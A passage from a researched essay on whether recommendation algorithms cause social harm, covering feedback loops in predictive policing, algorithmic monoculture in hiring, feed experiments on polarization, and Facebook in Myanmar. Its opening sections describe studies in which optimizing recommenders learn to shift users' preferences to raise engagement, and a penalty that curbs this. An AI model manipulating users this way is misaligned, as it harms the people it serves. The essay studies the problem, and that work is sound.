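The danger therefore depends on how far ahead the software optimizes and on whether people change in this way. A feed that optimizes for the short term may also change its users, but only by accident.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, 2020) examines how a short-sighted system might become far-sighted without anyone intending it. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the population its own data come from. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between a move that earned a larger reward immediately and one that earned less but improved the next round. The researchers trained it to consider only the current round, so it had no apparent reason to choose the second move. Then they added an outer training loop, which ran many copies of the program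 and periodically replaced the worst performers with variations on the best. Some copies learned to choose the second move, because the outer loop favored copies that did best over time. Another test simulated a feed that influenced its users' interests, and there the outer loop improved the program's predictions partly by changing the users.

Companies run something like an outer loop when they test many versions of a feed on random groups of users and keep the versions that bring people back. A version that slowly made people more predictable could win these tests even if none of its engineers had thought of doing that. But the tests would have to run long enough for the change to start bringing people back, and Narayanan says that most are much too short. One exception was a year-long Facebook experiment, which found that more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it later.

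Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied far-sighted systems in "Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" (2022). Their simulated users chose among items and gradually adjusted their tastes to what they expected to find. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement pushed those tastes towards whatever was easiest to satisfy. The researchers then penalized the recommender for moving tastes outside a range they considered safe, such as the drift that would have occurred without it. It stopped manipulating the users and still kept them engaged.

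Both papers show that the incentive can exist and that software can find it, but neither involved real users. The researchers wrote the rules by which tastes changed, so the simulations cannot show whether a month of outrage would give anyone a taste for it, or whether extreme views make people easier to predict. Feeds also predict behavior badly, which is a modest reason to doubt that they have made people very predictable. Narayanan reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts that the software recommends, and with only a little over 5 percent on TikTok.

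### Learning from data that the algorithm helped to create

Predictive policing programs use records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers find crimes mostly where they patrol, and those crimes enter the records. In "Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues analyzed the resulting feedback loop using a simple model of colored balls in an urn.

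Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The urn starts with one red ball for North and one blue ball for South. Each morning the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. For simplicity, assume they always find one crime, which they record by adding another ball of the same color.

On the first day each district has a 1 in 2 chance of a patrol. If the police draw red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and North's chance on the second day is 2 in 3. The chance that North gets both patrols is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. South has the same chance of getting both, which leaves 1/3 for one patrol each. Likewise, after 100 days every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely, so there is a slightly better than even chance that one district has received at least three-quarters of the patrols. If the police had tossed a coin every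 morning instead, that chance would be less than one in a million.

The records would seem to justify the patrols, because most of the recorded crime would be in the district with most of the police. No one could tell from the records that the difference began by chance.

Real police departments start with records shaped by past patrols. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 blue because officers used to spend more time in North, North's share will stay close to 60 percent, however much data the program collects. The result is worse when the districts have even slightly different crime rates. If a patrol finds a crime 11 percent of the time in North and 10 percent in South, a proportionate split would send about 52 percent of patrols to North, but nearly all of them eventually go there under the urn model.

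Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy. The more often the program sends officers to a district, the less weight it should give to the crimes they find there. If North receives 80 percent of the patrols, the program adds a ball for only 20 percent of the crimes that officers find there, and for 80 percent of those they find in South. This cancels the effect of the uneven patrols, and the urn settles at the true ratio. Including crimes that residents report also helps, because these depend less on the patrols, but in the model this weakens the loop without removing it.

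Evidence from real cities is mixed. In "To Predict and Serve?" (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial program, in Oakland, California, where police were not using it. When they ran its algorithm on the city's drug crime records, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

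In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler published a randomized trial from Los Angeles, where officers followed the algorithm's map on some days and a human analyst's on others. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. One limitation is that Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol. A more important one is that the analysts also drew on police records, so the trial could not detect a bias that both kinds of map shared.

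### Making the same mistake everywhere

If ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is one in 10 billion. If all ten use the same screening software, with the same error rate, the chance is one in 10. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same, but they all fall on the same people, who cannot get a job at any of the ten.

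Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. In "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021), they proved that it can leave the employers worse off too, even if the software is more accurate than the people it replaces.

Their model has firms that take turns hiring from the same pool. Suppose that there are two firms, each hiring one person, and three applicants, of whom two are good and one is bad. A human reviewer ranks the bad applicant first 20 percent of the time, second 40 percent and last 40 percent. The algorithm ranks him first only 5 percent of the time, second 50 percent and last 45 percent, so it is better. (These numbers are invented, and neither method favors one good applicant over the other.)

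With separate reviewers, the firm that hires first takes the bad applicant 20 percent of the time. In the other 80 percent of cases, the second firm chooses between him and one good applicant, and its reviewer prefers him 40 percent of the time. The second firm therefore hires him in 32 percent of all cases, which brings his total chance of getting a job to 52 percent.

If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires him only 5 percent of the time. The second firm then hires the next person on the same list, without the benefit of a fresh assessment, and 50 percent of the time that person is him. He gets a job in 55 percent of cases.

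The firms would adopt the algorithm anyway. This table gives one firm's chance of hiring the bad applicant if each firm is equally likely to go first.

| | Rival uses a reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a reviewer | 26% | 29% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 14.5% | 27.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up at 27.5 percent, when they could have had 26 percent by keeping their reviewers. The loss is small here, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would eliminate it. Monoculture is a worry when the loss remains, above all for the person whom the shared algorithm ranks last. Trading programs that react to the same signal raise a related problem, and one program's sale can also trigger the next.

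"Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes" (Connor Toups and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial software that recognizes images, speech and text. It found that competing products all failed on the same input more often than they would if their errors were independent. Some inputs are simply difficult, so this doesn't prove that the products copied one another's faults, but the cause makes little difference to someone whose voice none of them can understand.

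### Why a company may not stop

A company that discovers a harm still has to decide whether to reduce it, and doing so may drive users away. Facebook once asked users which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained software to distinguish them. Narayanan recounts that the first successful version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook then deployed a weaker version.

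Competition makes this kind of decision harder. Suppose two companies each run a feed with 100 million users, and each could install a filter that removes the worst posts but makes its feed a little less exciting. If only one company installs the filter, 2 million of its users move to the other, but if both install it, nobody moves. Both companies might prefer both having the filter to neither having one, but each would gain 2 million users by leaving its own off.

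Facebook responded faster to a drop in usage than to a warning about outrage, which suggests that usage mattered more to it. In April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would rely less on the metric and show more video. The warning about outrage came in November 2018, but Facebook did not cut the angry emoji's weight to zero until about October 2020. The comparison is a little unfair, because a loss of users is much easier to measure than a decline in political debate.

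That difficulty hinders even a company with good intentions. A firm normally tests a change by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. If a ranking change damages an election, both groups end up with the same government, so the comparison shows no difference between them. Narayanan concludes that this kind of experiment cannot measure such harm even in theory.

Commercial pressure can also work in users' favor. An engineer on Netflix's recommender system, commenting on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so it has reason to offer what people are willing to pay for. The engineer added that people say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch reality shows about crime, and asked which preference a company should have respected if it gave them the documentaries and they canceled.

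### Rohin Shah's objections

Shah, whose criticism led Vendrov and Nixon to add a note to their essay, was not convinced either way about whether recommender systems had a major problem. The essay offered four links as evidence of harm. Two led to news articles, which Shah ignores on principle, one to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one to a paper about phones, whose argument might apply equally to email. Vendrov, who had come to share Shah's view of the evidence over the previous year, said that the case for working on recommender systems didn't depend on that evidence.

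A later audit by Milli and colleagues provides better evidence because it compares the same users' feeds with and without ranking. None of the sources linked in the essay made this comparison. The audit supports a narrower claim than the essay, which originally listed addiction, damaged relationships and radicalization as harms.

Shah next objected that without a clear problem to solve, nobody can know whether a change would help or hurt. Vendrov replied that some changes would probably be good anyway, such as ranking by users' considered judgment or letting them instruct a feed in plain language. Shah answered that each could go wrong. Companies can collect only so many considered judgments, and software that learns from too few might recommend something dreadful that the examples didn't cover. People might ask a plain-language feed for proof that their opponents are terrible, and get as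 much as they wanted.

The audit contains a real case of what he imagined. Milli and colleagues took the 20 or so tweets that each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten that the person most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell by a large amount without the extra one-sidedness. The problem may therefore be solvable, but nobody could have ruled it out by asking users what they wanted.

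Shah argued that recommender systems are unlike the AI systems that worry safety researchers most, because they do not make plans in new situations. Vendrov replied that companies were training a small but growing share of recommender systems by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a total reward. Google engineers had reported using it for YouTube in 2019. Such systems, he said, could carry out complex and novel sequences of actions. Shah asked how he knew this, since he thought reinforcement learning usually produces software that repeats what worked before, except possibly in the largest projects, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

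Vendrov did not answer that objection in the exchange, and the simulations of preference change don't settle it, because they show what a far-sighted recommender could do rather than what YouTube's does. The objection is much weaker against the other mechanisms. Drawing colored balls from an urn involves no planning, for example, but an algorithm that works this way can still send police to the same district for years.

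## Do social media feeds divide societies?

Ranking by engagement gives angry and partisan posts extra reach, as the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues showed. These posts may not change anyone's politics, because people may scroll past them or soon forget them. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether feeds affect political views by altering the feeds of tens of thousands of people and then surveying them.

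Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Survey researchers ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who gives her own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50. The economist Cunningham (2023), who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, reports that the gap in the United States grew from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, a rise of 1.1 standard deviations (SD).

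### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to run experiments on consenting users. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence. He still considered the studies rigorous, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

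In the best-known experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) replaced the ranked feeds of a random group of users with chronological ones for three months, from late September to late December. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw almost 50 percent less uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. They did not differ significantly from other users in affective polarization, polarization over issues or political knowledge.

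Other experiments in the series removed or reduced particular kinds of content and had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for some of them, cut the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54 percent to 36 percent. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each. Removing reshared posts lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 SD but did not affect polarization. Cunningham estimates that none of these three changes moved affective polarization by as much as 0.03 SD. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks also had no detectable effect.

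But Facebook altered its ranking while the experiments were running. Around the election it made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Using another set of Meta's data, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. The algorithm in the experiment therefore probably showed users less untrustworthy news than the one Facebook normally ran.

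This matters most for the claim that ranking protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share of such content by 24 percent throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged, the difference without them would have been only about 22 percent. This correction is crude because the measures covered only part of the three months and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

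The criticism does less to weaken the finding about attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment from the same election, which reduced people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent. The experiment found no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material. A cut of 24 percent is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect. But the emergency measures may have changed the feed in other ways, and Meta has not disclosed the exact timing or effects of most of the measures.

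### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues removed ranking from the feeds of people who had used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of introducing it. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. About 76 percent of the people in the study had been using the ranked feed, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 active American users completed the experiment, which X had no part in.

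The table gives the effect of each switch, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that matter to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Has an unfavorable view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
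| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 SD | +0.002 SD |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are the only statistically significant ones in the table. Switching it on also moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The estimates for switching it on are imprecise because they come from the 1,206 people who began with a chronological feed, and the 4.7-point effect could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Three times as many people began with the ranked feed, so a small sample does not explain why switching it off had no significant effect.

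Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed contained 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations and 27 percent more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common and liberal posts 3 percent more common. Someone who follows an activist after seeing her posts in the ranked feed will still see them after switching to the chronological feed, because it shows posts from the accounts a person follows. People who had used the algorithm for years had already followed many accounts this way, and they still followed them after it was switched off.

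At the end of the experiment, the researchers checked what people's chronological feeds would contain. Among people who had started with a chronological feed, those who had spent seven weeks on the ranked one would see 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not switched. This is good evidence that the algorithm has a lasting influence on what people see, but weaker evidence that changes in their opinions last, because the researchers didn't switch the same people to the ranked feed and then back again.

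People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who accept the default. In this sample, those who chose it were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but personality might still explain some of it.

It is unclear whether anyone at X intended the shift to the right. The experiment ended almost a year before Elon Musk, X's owner, endorsed Trump, and earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content in 2016, when the company had other owners. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of an algorithm that promoted whatever was most engaging, which at that time happened to be conservative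 content. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change only the ranking of hostile political posts on X. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

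The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For one group, the extension then pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91 percent fewer of them than a control group. For another, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

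People who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of the long-term American trend. The margins of error are wide, and the 2.1-degree shift could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4.1. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the feed with fewer hostile posts, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it didn't measure how long the extra warmth lasted.

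Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers either kept their normal feeds or received one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, while another added stories from 95 credible news outlets.

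Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 SD across the alternatives. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which would reverse about two and a half years of the American trend. The 1.5-degree change is not directly comparable with the result from X, because people in the longer experiment grew cooler towards their own party as well as warmer towards the other.

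Stray and colleagues had chosen ten outcomes in advance. If these were independent, luck alone would make at least one look statistically significant about 40 percent of the time. The estimates for all five alternative feeds pointed towards less polarization, which is reassuring, although only two were significant on their own. The new feeds did not significantly change support for partisan violence. People rated their experience slightly worse, but they spent a little more time on X and a little less on Facebook and Reddit, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

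On X and Facebook, independent researchers mostly have to rearrange or add to what the company's algorithm has selected. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build whole feeds. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,000 American partisans on Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the reach of extreme and very frequent posters.

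The engagement feed contained 5 percent more hostile, moralizing and emotional content than the chronological feed before the election and 23 percent more after it. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that moral outrage rose by nearly 80 percent after the election. People on the engagement feed came to believe that others in their network disliked the opposing party about 4.5 points more. But their own views on issues did not become detectably more extreme, and they did not post or share differently. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result might be different on a network with more conservatives.

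### Why the results differ

The experimental results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027 SD, which is about as large as the margin of error in the 2020 experiments (roughly ±0.03 SD). An effect of that size could have been present on Facebook in 2020 without reaching statistical significance. Cunningham criticizes researchers and journalists for reporting those results as "no effect" instead of stating how large an effect the experiments could rule out.

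The results also depend on what the researchers removed. A chronological feed on Facebook contained less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes may have canceled out. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts and little else, so this was less likely to happen in their experiment.

The platforms also differ in how much politics they carry. Political posts made up about 7 percent of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, the share was 32 percent, partly because the researchers accepted only people whose feeds contained a reasonable amount of politics. Changing the ranking can have little effect on the political attitudes of someone whose feed contains little politics.

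Finally, some attitudes change more easily than others. A person's opinion of Zelensky may depend on what she has read this month, while her feelings about Republicans may go back to childhood. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm shifted opinions on current events but found no effect on party loyalty. If they had asked only about polarization, as many earlier researchers did, they would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

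### Echo chambers and radicalization

According to the echo chamber theory, a feed learns which side a person is on, shows her mostly that side, and so makes her more extreme. Nyhan and colleagues measured how much like-minded content all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in 2020. The median user got 50 percent of her content from like-minded sources and 15 percent from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. Most people's feeds therefore leaned towards their own side without shutting out other sources, and the team's experiment suggests that this leaning had little effect on users' attitudes.

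Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that X's algorithm favors posts at odds with users' stated values (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). It may therefore do almost the opposite of building an echo chamber. The algorithm may favor these posts because people reply to posts they dislike, according to Petrova (*Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026). Such a feed does show people posts from the other side, but mainly ones that annoy them.

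A stronger claim is that recommendations radicalize some people, leading them step by step towards extremism. Much of the research on this concerns YouTube. In "Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels" (2023), Annie Chen and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. A very small group did nearly all the viewing of extremist channels, and most of them already held strong racial or gender resentments. They usually reached these channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to anyone else.

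In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, using a site built to resemble YouTube. Recommendations that favored one side had little effect on viewers' opinions, although the exposure was brief. The experiments do not settle what effect YouTube's recommendations had before 2019, when YouTube changed them to reduce the spread of conspiracy theories and similar material.

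Evidence from inside Facebook is less comforting. In 2020 Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a 2016 internal presentation had attributed 64 percent of all extremist group joins to the company's recommendation tools. This strongly suggests that recommendations sometimes matter, though it doesn't show how many people would have found the groups anyway, or how many became more extreme after joining.

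Experiments that compare averages would miss radicalization if it were rare. If a feed had turned one in a million of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States towards political violence in 2020, that would have been 231 people, more than enough to cause a national crisis. An experiment with 23,377 participants would probably include none of them. Extreme behavior on these platforms is very concentrated. In the Bluesky experiment, only 13.6 percent of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the top 5 percent accounted for three-quarters of that engagement.

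### From individuals to a whole society

In Cunningham's summary, the 2020 experiments reduced one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15 percent for six weeks, while her friends and family used the platform as before. He estimates that social media's total effect on polarization could be 10 or 20 times what those experiments would have measured. Multiplying 0.03 SD by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 SD, between a quarter and about half of the rise in polarization since 1978. Given the margins of error, he thinks the results are consistent even with social media having caused the entire rise.

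Social media is unlikely to explain most of the rise in American polarization up to 2020, though it may have made a smaller contribution. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media arrived, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also spread a great deal of partisan material in the United States. Several other countries where social media is widely used have become less polarized.

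Extrapolating from short experiments can also exaggerate the effects of feeds. Seeing fewer hostile posts for a week made X users about 2 degrees warmer towards their opponents. At that rate, a year would warm them by more than the thermometer's full range of 100 degrees, so the effect must level off or fade. Six months of altered feeds moved Stray and colleagues' participants by only 1.5 degrees. They argue that applying their rankings to everybody would achieve more, because people who are less polarized share less polarizing material with their friends. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

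The hardest effects to measure are those on the people who write the posts. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful* that the largest effect of social media is on producers, who see how well each post does and adjust the next one. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) makes a similar argument about misinformation. If a senator becomes more aggressive because aggression does well on X, people in both the treatment and control groups of an experiment will hear her, as will constituents who have never used X. Comparing the groups would therefore not reveal the effect. Damage to an election would be missed for the same reason, since it would affect both groups.

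This objection is strongest for X. About 21 percent of American adults use it, but they include many journalists and politicians, who carry its arguments into newspapers and parliaments. Politicians' posts there also seem to matter. *The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, 2026) found in a field experiment that hiding political leaders' posts from people's X timelines made them less susceptible to misinformation. However, nobody has measured how far ranking changed what the leaders wrote. The complaints that Polish and other European parties made to Facebook in 2019 are suggestive, but they are the parties' own accounts.

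Comparing whole places avoids part of the problem, because people in the same place share the same local politics. In "3G Internet and Confidence in Government" (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya followed the spread of fast mobile internet through 116 countries. They found that as it arrived, people's confidence in their government fell, mainly where the state did not censor the internet, and that populist parties in Europe gained votes.

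Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared American counties where Twitter use differed, partly because of who happened to attend a 2007 festival where it was promoted. They estimated that 10 percent more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016 and 2020. These effects are large enough to matter politically, but neither study separates the effect of the ranking algorithm from that of everything else people do online. The Twitter result is also the opposite of what the later experiment on X found, which suggests that a platform's political slant can change.

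### Whether this could be a catastrophe

The evidence is enough to show a systemic risk under the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets no minimum size for such risks. The Act requires companies to look for effects such as an algorithm quietly shifting people's views on a war and a criminal investigation. California's SB 53 does not cover ordinary feeds.

None of the experiments found a measurable increase in support for violence, let alone deaths, so their results are very far from the academic thresholds for catastrophe of 10 million deaths or serious harm to a tenth of humanity. To come near that scale, a feed would have to contribute to a civil war or to the collapse of democracy in several large countries. Researchers disagree about even the first step, which is whether affective polarization weakens support for democracy. Some political scientists find that it makes people more tolerant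 of undemocratic behavior by their own side, while David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood found in a set of experiments that reducing it did not make people more committed to democratic norms.

The most realistic way for a small average effect to have a very large result is by deciding a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. Al Gore would have won if one Florida voter in 20,000 had switched to him from Bush, and no experiment on feeds could detect an effect that small. But almost anything else that influences voters could also decide an election that close. Researchers later estimated that Gore lost more than 2,000 votes because of a confusing ballot paper in Palm Beach County.

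Almost all the experiments took place in the United States, where courts, newspapers and competing parties can limit some of the effects of a bad feed. They provide little evidence about what the same ranking does in a country where one ethnic group is already threatening another.

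## Did Facebook's algorithms contribute to genocide in Myanmar?

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began driving the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the west of the country, killing thousands. Facebook was by then the main way people in Myanmar got news online, and for years its users had read posts calling the Rohingya animals, terrorists and invaders. No other well-documented case links a ranking algorithm so closely to mass death. But the army wrote much of the propaganda, and Facebook's moderators failed to remove it, so the algorithm's part is hard to isolate.

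### The killings and the flight

The violence came in two waves. On October 9, 2016, an armed group called the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army attacked police posts in northern Rakhine State, and the army's response drove about 87,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh by the following February. The group attacked again on August 25, 2017. Soldiers and police, joined by some civilians, then shot, stabbed and raped villagers and burned their homes. The burning and bulldozing of villages continued into 2018. More than 700,000 people fled in this second wave, and about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed, according to Solomon (2026) in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* The European Commission's *Rohingya victims confront Myanmar Military in genocide case* (2026) puts the number of refugees at 740,000.

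Estimates of the death toll vary much more. An army inquiry in November 2017 counted 376 dead, all of whom it called terrorists. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, surveyed refugees in Bangladesh and estimated that violence had killed at least 6,700 people in the first month, including 730 children under five. Its surveys missed families with no survivors. The UN's Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. Mohshin Habib and colleagues, who also interviewed refugees, estimated about 24,000.

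In November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, accepted that at least 10,000 people had died, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports that the court also found that security forces had killed 1.2 percent of the Rohingya in the country.

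### The army's propaganda

The best evidence about Facebook concerns how the army used it. In *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the IIMM, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, examined 43 pages that Facebook had removed in August 2018. It concluded that the pages formed a single network tied to the army. Many shared administrators or internet addresses, and identical posts sometimes appeared on several pages within minutes.

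AFP's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that most of the pages, 37 in all, hid their link to the army, and that some claimed to cover celebrities and popular culture. Between July and December 2017 the network published 10,485 items of hate speech, or about 57 a day. The army also campaigned openly. The page of the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers, and a week into the massacres the commander, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that Myanmar had "no Rohingya race".

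According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic highly secretive Facebook campaign*, hundreds of soldiers worked on the campaign in shifts and timed their posts for when the most people were online. That tactic, like posting dozens of times a day, would work at least as well in a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts at the top. Anyone who followed a celebrity page for gossip would have received the hateful posts too, with or without ranking.

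Some of the propaganda never passed through a ranked feed. CCDCOE's *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)* describes how military intelligence warned both Buddhists and Muslims, around the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, that the other side was about to strike. Many of these warnings spread as private messages on Facebook Messenger, which people forwarded to their friends. This was deliberate misuse by the army, whatever Facebook's engineers intended.

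### The moderators who were not there

Until 2014 a SIM card in Myanmar could cost more than $200. Then the government let in foreign phone companies, the price fell to about $1.50, and by 2018 some 20 million people, more than a third of the population, were using Facebook. The company hired moderators far more slowly. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reports that in mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. Meta has never disclosed how many it had in 2017.

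Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told American senators in April 2018 that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese-language content reviewers. Four months later, Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) still found more than a thousand hateful posts and comments on the site. It also found that Facebook's translation tool translated a Burmese post calling for killing Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

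Reporting a post to Facebook often achieved nothing. The UN mission repeatedly reported one that called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly helping its investigators. People had shared the post more than 1,000 times, and some comments called for his death. The mission described Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective".

Activists warned Facebook of the danger repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, according to Amnesty, and some flew to the company's headquarters in California to do so. In 2015 David Madden, an entrepreneur working in the country, told staff at the headquarters that Facebook might play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. Two people had already died in July 2014, in riots in the city of Mandalay that followed a viral post falsely accusing two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl.

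In 2018 an independent assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook accepted this conclusion (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *The Architecture of Hate*). But a shortage of moderators is a staffing failure that would have done harm however Facebook ranked posts. If Facebook had removed the army's 43 pages in July 2017 instead of August 2018, their posts would have disappeared from both ranked and chronological feeds.

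Moderation may be weakening again. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) argues that platforms have cut back moderation while hatred of Rohingya refugees surges elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

### What the ranking did

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN mission, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the violence, according to The Diplomat (2021). The mission's written report that year was more careful, calling the role of social media "significant" and recommending an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. The mission also regretted that Facebook had provided no figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

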